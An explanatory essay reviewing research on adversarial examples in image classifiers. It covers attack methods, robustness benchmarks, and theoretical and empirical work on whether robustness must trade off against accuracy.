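# Is the brittleness of advanced perception systems the price of their capability?

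## What does it mean to say that brittleness is the price of capability?

Adversarial examples are inputs altered on purpose, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning system misjudge them. Most research on them concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck". In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe an ordinary neural network that classifies images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The network classifies 94.78% of unaltered test photographs correctly. Its accuracy drops to 0% when an attacker can shift every colour value in a photograph by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, a change of about 3% that people seldom notice.

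The network is both accurate and brittle. Brittleness here means making large errors in response to changes that should not matter to the task, and capability means how well and how widely a system performs on ordinary inputs. On one view, brittleness is a defect of today's training methods that better methods will remove. On the other, brittleness is the price of capability, because the same sensitivity to faint patterns that raises a classifier's accuracy to 95% also lets an attacker fool it, and a designer who removes that sensitivity loses some of the accuracy. Whether this second view holds depends a good deal on the kind of brittleness and on how strictly one reads "price".

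### How an attacker finds the harmful change

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Programmers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The classifier passes these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce ten scores, one per category, and its label is the category with the highest score. The arithmetic depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm computes a "loss", a number that grows when the classifier gives the correct category a low score. It then computes the gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed a little, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

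An attacker uses the same machinery the other way round. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker computes how the loss would change if each of the 3,072 input numbers moved a little. Then each number moves in whichever direction raises the loss. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, does this in a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

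Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss, and ε the largest change the attacker may make to any one number. A stronger version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and moves any number that goes outside the allowed range back to its edge. Each shift has little effect alone, but thousands of them do harm together because they all push the scores the same way. Random noise pushes in random directions and mostly cancels out.

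The comparison with noise goes back to the discovery of the effect in deep networks. Spammers had been getting past mail filters by adding harmless words since at least 2004, but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, expected a good image network's answer to survive small changes. They found that they could change it almost at will, and coined the term "adversarial examples". In one test on handwritten digits, alterations with an average size of 0.058 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. The researchers also altered assorted photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, had labelled correctly, so that it labelled every one an ostrich.

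Their most consequential finding was that many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design, or networks that had learned from a separate set of images. Researchers now call this transfer. It meant that the weakness could not be an accident of one training run. It had to come from something the networks shared, which might be the data, the training procedure or the task itself. The price-of-capability view is one proposal about what that shared source is.

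### Budgets and scores

To compare systems, researchers fix a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by up to 8 steps each. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single value by half its full range, or every value by about 2.3 steps. These are the standard CIFAR-10 budgets on the public leaderboard that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced. For ImageNet, which has more and larger images, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

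Each system then gets two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

Strictly, an image should count as robust only if no permitted change defeats the classifier. Nobody can check this by trying every change. With whole-step changes of up to 8 in either direction, a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 options for each of its 3,072 values, and the number of combinations has more than 3,700 digits. Croce and colleagues point out that exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that every known method can take impractically long as the problem grows. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the images that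 survive. An image may survive because it is robust or because the attack missed a change that would have worked, so the measured score is an upper bound on the true one. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving for particular images that no permitted change succeeds, but this bound is often far too low to be of much use.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed how loose the upper bound can be by retesting 49 published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. One of these uses a loss designed for extremely confident networks, where the usual loss can go flat and leave the attack no slope to follow. The third attack searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth makes random changes and looks only at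 the output scores, without using gradients. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One model fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, and another from 31.4% to zero.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test. It has become the standard one, and RobustBench still used it as of *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). A defence can pass it and still be weak. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that adds random noise to several resized copies of an image and pools predictions from its inner layers. It kept about 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. When they tailored an attack to it, averaging over the randomness and bypassing the pooling step that had hidden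 the gradients, robust accuracy fell to 11%.

The bound seems to be tight for more conventional defences. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports that seventeen attacks together lowered the scores of the top-ranked CIFAR-10 models by less than one point compared with AutoAttack. All seventeen could miss the same weakness, but it is still reasonable to trust the leaderboard figures to within a point or so, except for new kinds of defence that no one has seriously tried to break. Any remaining error makes a defence look more robust than it is. The 0% in the opening case cannot be an overestimate, because no score can be lower.

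### Training against the attacker

The most durable defence is adversarial training, which shows the network attacked images while it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work follows:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \underset{(x,\,y)}{\text{average}}\;\; \max_{\|\delta\|\,\le\,\varepsilon}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

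In the innermost part of the formula, the attacker takes an image x with correct label y and picks the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible while keeping its size ‖δ‖ within the budget ε. The formula then averages this worst-case loss over the images that the system will meet, and the trainer picks the weights θ that make the average as small as possible. In practice, PGD attacks a batch of training images, the trainer adjusts the weights to handle the attacked versions, and PGD starts again on the next batch.

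The formula contains no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The attacker can leave the image unaltered, so the loss on the unaltered image can never exceed the worst-case loss, and a network that drove the whole expression close to zero would be both accurate and robust. If the two goals conflict, the cause must be the images, the limits of the network, or the search for good weights. Real networks do fall short of this. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

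### Three kinds of brittleness

Everything so far concerns small worst-case changes, where an opponent looks for the most harmful alteration within a tight limit. Perception systems also fail under natural distribution shift, when the kind of input changes without anyone intending harm, as with a new camera or fog. RobustBench keeps a separate ranking for something close to this. The test images have visible corruptions that mimic natural ones, and the score is an average over corruption types and severities instead of a worst case chosen by an opponent.

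Rare structured inputs are another kind. They almost never occur by chance, but they have a definite pattern that someone can build. Researchers 3D-printed a toy turtle whose texture made a Google image classifier label it a rifle from any angle. The security company McAfee used a two-inch strip of black tape to make a Tesla's camera system misread a speed-limit sign. The tape is easy to see, and although it covers few pixels, it changes them completely, so it would far exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

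Robustness to one kind of change does not automatically carry over to the others, and Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. The price-of-capability argument fits small worst-case changes best, because such changes are large enough to overturn faint patterns. Failures caused by a strip of tape don't need that explanation. Even a proof that capable systems must be vulnerable to imperceptible changes would not settle whether they must also fail on fog and tape.

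### The argument in four premises

In its usual form the argument runs like this:

1. Systems become accurate by using every pattern that predicts the right answer. Training rewards correct labels and nothing else, so a pattern earns its place by helping, whether or not a person would ever look at it.
2. Many of these patterns are faint. They consist of small regularities spread over many pixels.
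3. Faint patterns are cheap to reverse. Suppose, for illustration, that some texture is on average 2 steps brighter in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs. An attacker with a budget of 8 steps can wipe out that difference and put the opposite one in its place.
4. Giving the faint patterns up costs accuracy, because some photographs offer the system little else to go on.

Researchers call a pattern of this sort a non-robust feature, meaning that it predicts the right answer on ordinary data but a small perturbation can reverse it. The first three premises, if true, explain why accurate systems are brittle, but they do not show that brittleness is the price of accuracy. A classifier might use faint patterns only because they are convenient, and do just as well if it were trained not to rely on them. The claim that brittleness is a price therefore depends on the fourth premise, for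 which the evidence is hardest to interpret. Researchers have suspected a tradeoff since nearly the beginning of the field. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) already noted that no model had resisted attack while keeping top accuracy on clean inputs.

A recent preprint, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026), links faint patterns to accuracy by comparing two designs for a network's last layer. The usual design scores each category by a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers extract. The alternative measures how far those features lie from the category's average. Wang derives conditions under which the weighted sum reacts more strongly to a given small shift in the features, and argues that these conditions nearly always hold in networks with many features. The mathematics is the same whether the shift comes from an attacker or from a natural difference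 between two photographs, so the distance-based layer holds up better under attack but is worse at telling similar categories apart. This illustrates the premises in one component of a network, but it doesn't show that every design faces the same choice. Wang also proposes a hybrid layer meant to keep both strengths, so Wang apparently doesn't consider the trade-off unavoidable.

Other explanations compete with the premises. Salvatore and colleagues attribute the weakness to the vast size of a network's "perceptual manifold", the set of all images that it confidently places in one category.

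### Four senses of "necessary"

If the fourth premise is true of every classifier built so far, that could be a fact about the world or a fact about the last decade or so of engineering. People who call brittleness "inevitable" don't always say which they mean, and the word can mean at least four things. In the table, "both" means clean accuracy on a par with the best ordinarily trained models and robust accuracy close to it, at a stated budget.

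| Reading of "necessary" | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | No classifier of any kind has both | One classifier that has both, however slow or costly, or a proof that one exists |
| Out of reach of the data | No learner can reach both from the available examples, even with unlimited computation | A learner that does reach both from those examples, at whatever cost |
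| Out of reach of computation | No affordable procedure can find such a classifier from those examples and run it | A procedure with a provably affordable cost, or a successful run |
| Out of reach of present methods | No existing method produces such a classifier | A working model that has both and withstands attacks tailored to it |

Each of the four readings implies the weaker ones. If no accurate and robust classifier can exist, then no amount of data is enough to learn one, no feasible computation can find one, and no present method can produce one. The reverse does not follow, so a long run of failed defences is good evidence that the goal is out of reach of present methods, but only weak evidence for the stronger readings. A single accurate and robust model, trained on the available images with feasible computation, would refute all four readings, while the mere existence of such a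 classifier would refute only the claim of impossibility. Human vision would prove that one exists if it turned out to be accurate and robust at the same perturbation budget, but this would tell us little about how many images or how much computation a machine needs.

Croce and colleagues describe the standard perturbation budgets as small enough that an image's true label should stay the same everywhere within them. If that holds for every image, the correct labelling is itself a classifier with perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy. A proof that no classifier can have both must therefore describe a setting in which the assumption fails for some images.

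The two middle readings concern the resources that robustness requires, and most of the current disagreement is about them. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. The extra computation might be large but still feasible. What is feasible also changes as image collections grow and hardware gets cheaper, so a verdict on either reading needs to specify a date and a budget.

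Anyone who tries to refute the claim by building a model that is both capable and robust will again face the problem of measuring robustness. In 2024, the defence that Zhang and colleagues later broke seemed to achieve clean accuracy above 90% and near-record robust accuracy without adversarial training. Only a certificate, which proves a model's robustness mathematically, could settle such a claim, and certified accuracy remains far below the accuracy measured under attack. In practice, a refutation will be provisional and will become more credible each time a serious attempt to break the model fails.

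## Why might strong pattern-matching itself create the weakness?

The simplest classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and chooses between two categories by whether the total is above or below zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used this small machine to calculate how large the combined effect of many small changes can be. An attacker who may change every input by up to ε raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so every change pushes the total the same way. The total moves by

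$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|) = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

which comes to εmn for n inputs whose weights have average size m. No single change exceeds ε, yet the shift in the total keeps growing with n. If all the weights had the same size, the attacker's shift on the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image would be about 55 times the typical shift from random changes of ±ε.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses this calculation to find the smallest ε that changes the answer, which is the absolute value of the total divided by ‖w‖₁. The classifier is therefore easy to fool on any image whose total is small compared with ‖w‖₁. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the corresponding condition for the ℓ2 norm.

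The 2014 paper also tested the argument on a classifier of this type, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing the pixels by a quarter of their full range (ε = 0.25) raised the error rate to 99%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. The paper argued that deep networks have the same weakness because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. If so, brittleness results more from making networks easy to train than from making them accurate, and the paper suggested that better training algorithms might remove it.

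### Does the number of inputs matter?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the ordinary total grows in proportion to n, just as the attacker's shift does, so their ratio stays constant. They enlarged the images of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by more than 50, and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and making either one misclassify 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel.

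They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one category and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel in the right half equal weight. To change its answer, an attacker has to push the right half past grey, and by then a person would change their answer too.

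The linear explanation is harder to apply to deep networks. Many of them are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images divides into regions and the network applies one weighted sum within each region. The linear explanation assumes that an image and its attacked version share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie many regions apart, and that the attack direction crosses more boundaries than a random direction does. The assumption is therefore false, but small effects can still accumulate as the weights change between regions. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) found that a network's vulnerability closely tracks the average size of its gradients, as expected if small effects accumulate. It also proved that for many standard designs, before training, this vulnerability grows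 with the square root of the number of inputs, not in direct proportion as the 2014 argument had suggested.

A square root also appears in how faint a useful signal can be. Suppose each input carries a small signal of size η hidden in noise that is independent across inputs. Adding up n inputs multiplies the signal by n but the noise only by √n, so a classifier can reach the same accuracy from a signal that is fainter by a factor of √n. A fainter signal takes a smaller change to each input to reverse, so extra inputs create a weakness when they let a classifier rely on signals that would be useless individually. Enlarging a picture of a 7 doesn't have this effect, because each pixel keeps its old signal and the new pixels mostly repeat the old ones.

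### One strong feature and many faint ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a model around exactly this situation. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

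The feature x₁ is strong because it agrees with the label y with probability p. Each of the other d features independently follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, a single faint feature is nearly useless by itself, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, 0.03y, but a standard deviation of only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

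An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, which is 2η, can subtract 0.06y from every faint feature, changing the mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average is then three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so its sign is right about 0.1% of the time. The same budget can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, so its sign is still right 95% of the time.

Combining the strong feature with the faint ones doesn't help against this attack. The best possible classifier for ordinary inputs weights each feature by how much evidence it provides. It is 99.95% accurate on those inputs but about 0.6% accurate under the attack.

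Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this conflict. If p is at least 0.5 and below 1, and the ℓ∞ budget is at least 2η, then

$$\text{clean accuracy} \ge 1-\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.95 the factor p/(1−p) is 19, so a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs (δ = 1%) has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the ceiling is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which a classifier can reach by using the strong feature alone. The theorem holds whatever the classifier's design, computing power or training data, so within the model it supports the strongest reading of "necessary", that avoiding the tradeoff is impossible in principle.

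The proof works because an attacker who subtracts 2ηy from the faint features gives them exactly the distribution they have in ordinary inputs with the opposite label. A classifier cannot distinguish the two cases by these features, so it has to treat them alike.

The strong feature and the faint ones point to different labels on 5% of ordinary inputs, and on those the faint features are right. If the classifier follows the strong feature in a share q of these disagreements, it gets at least 5% × q of all ordinary inputs wrong, so q can be at most 20% if the error rate is 1%. Under attack, the faint features always point to the wrong label while the strong feature is still right 95% of the time, so they disagree on 95% of inputs. The classifier gets these right only when it follows the strong feature, so its accuracy under attack is at most 95% × 20% = 19%.

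In the remaining 5% of attacked inputs, all the features point to the wrong label, so a classifier could be right only by answering against all of them. Doing the same on ordinary inputs would make it wrong on the 95% where all the features agree and are right, so it would lose far more accuracy than it gained. Replacing the numbers with δ and p gives the general bound.

The model may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Any accurate classifier trained on such data has to use the faint features, so an attacker who pushes them all towards the wrong label fools classifiers trained on separate samples.

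### When the conflict shrinks or disappears

The theorem assumes a budget of at least twice the faint signal. The table shows how three classifiers in the worked example perform as the budget grows. The mixed classifier follows the average of the faint features when that average is more than 0.015 from zero, and otherwise follows the strong feature.

| ℓ∞ budget | Average of faint features | Strong feature alone | Mixed classifier |
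|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 99.9% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 0.015 (half of η) | 93.3% | 95% | 97.4% |
| 0.03 (η) | 50% | 95% | 89.0% |
| 0.06 (2η) | 0.1% | 95% | 6.3% |

When the attacker's budget is half of η, the mixed classifier has higher clean and robust accuracy than the strong feature, so there is hardly any conflict between the two. More faint features would remove the remaining conflict. With 40,000 of them at the same strength, their plain average would have 99.9% robust accuracy at that budget and almost perfect clean accuracy. Once the budget reaches η, the attacker can shift the mean of every faint feature to zero. Those features then carry no information, and no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 95%. At 2η, the mixed classifier's robust accuracy almost equals the theorem's upper bound.

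Real features would differ in strength, so gaining robustness means giving them up gradually. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the best linear classifier against an attacker who can change every feature by up to ε (an ℓ∞ attack), assuming each category follows a normal distribution. This classifier subtracts ε from the strength of every feature's signal before setting the weights, and it gives no weight to features with a signal weaker than ε.

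The conflict also weakens as p approaches 1. A classifier with a clean accuracy of 99.9% can have a robust accuracy of at most 1.9% if p is 0.95 and 9.9% if p is 0.99. If p is 0.999, the ceiling is 99.9%, which is no restriction. The theorem still applies to any p below 1, but when p is very close to 1 it restricts only classifiers with nearly perfect clean accuracy. Relying on the strong feature alone lowers clean accuracy by about five percentage points when p is 0.95 and by less than a tenth of a point when p is 0.999.

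Independence matters just as much, because averaging only removes noise that differs from one feature to the next. Suppose the noise in every pair of faint features had a correlation of just 0.01. The standard deviation of the average would never fall below 0.1, however many features were averaged, and the sign of the average would match the label only about 62% of the time. The best clean accuracy would be about 95%, which the strong feature reaches alone, so making the classifier robust would not reduce its clean accuracy. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so the 10,000 faint features have to represent patterns that a network extracts rather than individual pixels. Whether those patterns supply enough independent evidence is an empirical question.

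Whether a feature is "non-robust" depends on the kind of change an attacker can make, and a different norm can reverse which features are robust. An attacker needs an ℓ2 budget of 6 to push all 10,000 faint features by 0.06 each, but a budget of 1 is enough to erase the strong feature. Averaging the faint features gives a clean accuracy of 99.9% and a robust accuracy of 97.7% against an ℓ2 budget of 1.

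The conflict between clean and robust accuracy can also arise without faint features, and some proofs rely instead on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Dobriban and colleagues studied two categories that form overlapping clouds of points around different centres, with an attacker limited by the ℓ2 norm. When the categories are equally common, one classifier is best for both clean and robust accuracy. When one is more common, the best dividing line for robust accuracy lies further towards the rarer category. Suppose the clouds are one-dimensional and centred on −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 1 and 90% of the points in the first cloud, and the attacker can move each point by up to 0.5. By their formula, the best dividing line is at about 1.1 for clean accuracy and 2.2 for robust accuracy. Moving from the first line to the second lowers clean accuracy from 93.0% to 91.1% and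 raises robust accuracy from 87.8% to 90.1%. More data or computation cannot remove this conflict, but it is very mild compared with a fall from 99.9% to 0.1%.

### Is the attacked input still what it was?

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the theorem requires the classifier to give an attacked input its original label. But if a typical attacked input whose strong feature is still correct turned up in ordinary data, the odds would be more than three million to one that it belonged to the other category.

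Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, separates "relevant" perturbations, which change an input's true class, from "irrelevant" ones, which don't, and warns that mixing up definitions of robustness can make compatible claims seem contradictory. The theorem counts an answer as correct if it matches the label from before the attack. This standard is sensible for photographs, since a person looking at an altered photo of a cat still sees a cat. But if people can read the label from the altered photo, it must still contain information that the attacker couldn't change. When that information determines the label almost every time, photographs resemble the model with p close to 1, and the conflict is small.

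Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their model allows no classifier that is both robust and very accurate, and that human vision looks like a counterexample. They reply that people are less accurate than machines on some image collections, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, present systems may rely on non-robust features for their accuracy and lose some of it when training removes those features.

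Their second theorem supports the latter point within the model. It covers a standard linear classifier, the support vector machine, with faint features slightly stronger than in the worked example (η of at least 4/√d, or 0.04 for 10,000 features) and p no higher than 0.975. Ordinary training produces a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training on the same data gives all the weight to the strong feature and reaches an accuracy of p on both measures. At p = 0.975, it therefore lowers clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Because the objective in ordinary training doesn't reward robustness, a system can be extremely brittle even when making it robust would reduce its clean accuracy only slightly.

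They also tested the idea on real data, training a linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 7s with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very weakly linked to the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose link fell below a certain strength. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised robust accuracy from 13.7% to 76.1%. The published test figures are less usable because they put the adversarially trained classifier's robust accuracy above its clean accuracy, which is impossible.

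Tsipras and colleagues then trained the classifier in the ordinary way on only the pixels most strongly linked to the label. With few enough pixels, it was more robust than the adversarially trained one. As they added weaker pixels, its clean accuracy rose and its robustness fell. This matches the model's prediction, although a linear classifier distinguishing two digits is much simpler than a deep network classifying photographs. They also point out that some of the weak links may be accidents of a limited training set. A classifier that relies on such accidents becomes more brittle without gaining real accuracy.

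## Do real networks fail because of the clues that make them accurate?

Tsipras and colleagues designed the data in their model so that accuracy and robustness conflict. The same conflict arises in photographs only if real image collections also contain predictive, faint patterns that small changes to an image can reverse, and if trained networks use those patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in nine broad categories such as dogs, birds and insects.

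Nobody can list the faint patterns in a photograph and delete them by hand, so the researchers used trained networks as filters. A classifier's scores depend only on the list of numbers that its earlier layers produce, so that list contains everything about the image that affects the answer. The list should contain many brittle patterns after ordinary training but few after adversarial training.

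### Filtering out the faint patterns

The researchers adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a common network design, against changes to the image of up to 0.5 in ℓ2 distance. For each CIFAR-10 training photograph, they picked another photograph at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps until the robust network gave nearly the same list of numbers for both. They gave the adjusted image the first photograph's label. Because the pairing was random, anything left over from the starting image was useless for predicting that label, so the only reliable clues in the new collection were the ones the robust network used.

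They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks, and tested it on real photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure using an ordinarily trained network as the filter.

| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
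| Original photographs, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Images filtered through the robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Images filtered through an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Ordinary training normally gives almost no robustness, but on the filtered images it gave 48% robust accuracy at the smaller budget. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered that figure by no more than two points, although the AutoAttack test did not exist yet. Networks with other designs gave the same result, so the images had not simply encoded the first network's weights. Brittleness therefore depends on the images as well as the training method.

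The table doesn't separate the accuracy lost by making a network robust from the accuracy lost to the filtering itself. The network trained on robustly filtered images is about ten points less accurate than the ordinary one. But a network trained on images filtered through an ordinary network is also almost eight points less accurate, and it gained no robustness.

### Learning from wrong labels

The researchers also tried the opposite, keeping only the faint patterns as useful clues. They altered every training photograph to make an ordinarily trained network assign it to a chosen category, staying within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 so that the photograph looked almost the same as before. They then relabelled the photograph with that category. In one version they chose the category at random, and in the other they used the next category in the list, so each deer was labelled "dog" and each dog "frog".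 To a person, the second collection looks entirely mislabelled.

A new network trained on the randomly relabelled images classified 63.3% of real CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, and one trained on the shifted labels classified 43.7% correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training on correct labels gave 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random relabelling and 64.4% with shifted labels, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training. Chance is harder to define there because dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in the dataset.

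Researchers had tended to see adversarial perturbations as aberrations that exploit quirks of a network and carry no information about dogs or frogs. If this fully explained them, a network trained on them would learn nothing that worked on real photographs.

The labels in that training set are shifted, so images that look like dogs have the label "frog", and images with the label "dog" look like deer with a faint alteration. A network that relied on visible shapes would call a real dog a frog. But the trained network gave the correct label to 43.7% of test photographs and the shifted label to 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead, a network trained on the resulting images gave 5.8% correct labels and 65.5% shifted ones. Such small changes rarely alter a robust network's answer, so they added little of the target category to the images, and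 the new network learned from the shapes.

These experiments support the first three premises well. Perturbations too small for a person to notice changed the first network's answer, and they contained enough information about the real categories to teach a second network. The experiments also support the explanation that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted images, and the designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

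The fourth premise, that giving up the faint patterns lowers accuracy, doesn't hold in every case. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple two-feature problem in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training still produces a brittle classifier, because the classifier also uses a second predictive feature that it doesn't need. On their account, brittleness is a by-product of training for accuracy alone, and whether removing it lowers accuracy depends on the data.

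Ilyas and colleagues also argue that "brittle" is partly a human judgement. In their mathematical model, each category forms a cloud of points that is wide in some directions and narrow in others. A classifier fitted to the data responds strongly to a small shift along a narrow direction, because it measures the shift relative to the normal spread in that direction. The attacker's ℓ2 budget measures shifts the same way in every direction. They prove that the damage from an attack comes from the mismatch between these two ways of measuring distance, and that it is smallest when the cloud is equally wide in every direction. Adversarial training makes the classifier behave as though the narrow directions were wider, so it becomes less sensitive to them even where they are useful.

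### Could the useful information have come from elsewhere?

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to the paper in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that an attack might slightly alter visible features as well as faint ones. Suppose a feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. It is robust if an attacker can move it by only 0.1. When labels are assigned at random, the feature is at first unrelated to them, but each attack moves it by 0.1 towards the image's new label. A network could learn this weak correlation and then apply it to real photographs, where the feature has its full strength. Goh estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy on the randomly relabelled images.

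*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains that the shifted labels guard against this. With those labels, the visible features always point to the old category, and a small nudge can't reverse them, so a network that learned from them would do worse on real photographs. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% result.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. He trained a network on unaltered images that were all labelled wrongly, and it still worked on the original test set. As a possible explanation, Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a half-trained model might call a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear against green. A new network that learns from such labels to link green with "frog" will then get some real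 frogs right.

They regard this as support, since a network can learn something useful from such errors only if the features behind them are useful. That seems right, but Wallace's result means that success with wrong labels isn't enough to show that the useful patterns are faint, because they could be as visible as a green background. The evidence that they are faint comes from the size of the perturbations and from the contrast between the robust and the ordinary source network.

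### The same directions serve accuracy and attack

A year earlier, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) had reached a similar conclusion in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* by studying networks instead of data. An image made of 3,072 numbers is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a pattern that one can add to any image at any strength. Jetley and colleagues looked for directions that strongly affect a network's answer by measuring, for each category, where its boundary with the other categories curves most sharply.

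Moving an image along such a direction changes the category's score in much the same way whichever image one starts from. Adding faint diamond-shaped striping to a photograph of a deer made one CIFAR-10 network label it a frog, though the pattern has no obvious connection with frogs.

The researchers then kept only the images' components along chosen directions. In many cases, a fairly small number of sharply curved directions was enough for the network to make most of its decisions. Several standard attacks were concentrated in the directions that mattered most for classification, and an attack confined to less useful directions needed a much larger change to succeed.

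This suggests that a defence which discards the vulnerable directions must also lose accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this by shrinking 2,000 ImageNet photographs and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail, before passing them to AlexNet. The attacks had been computed for AlexNet without this step, and without it they changed the network's answer on every image.

| Width after shrinking | Clean accuracy | Answers changed by the original attack | By the attack at 2× size | By the attack at 10× size |
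|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 97.65% |
| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 88.30% |

Shrinking the images seems to help a great deal in the third column, but enlarging the perturbations restores most of their effect. Even at ten times the original size, their ℓ2 norm is only about 2% of the image's. Attacks designed for the shrunken images worked as well as the original attacks had on the full-size ones. So shrinking lowered the network's accuracy and added little real robustness.

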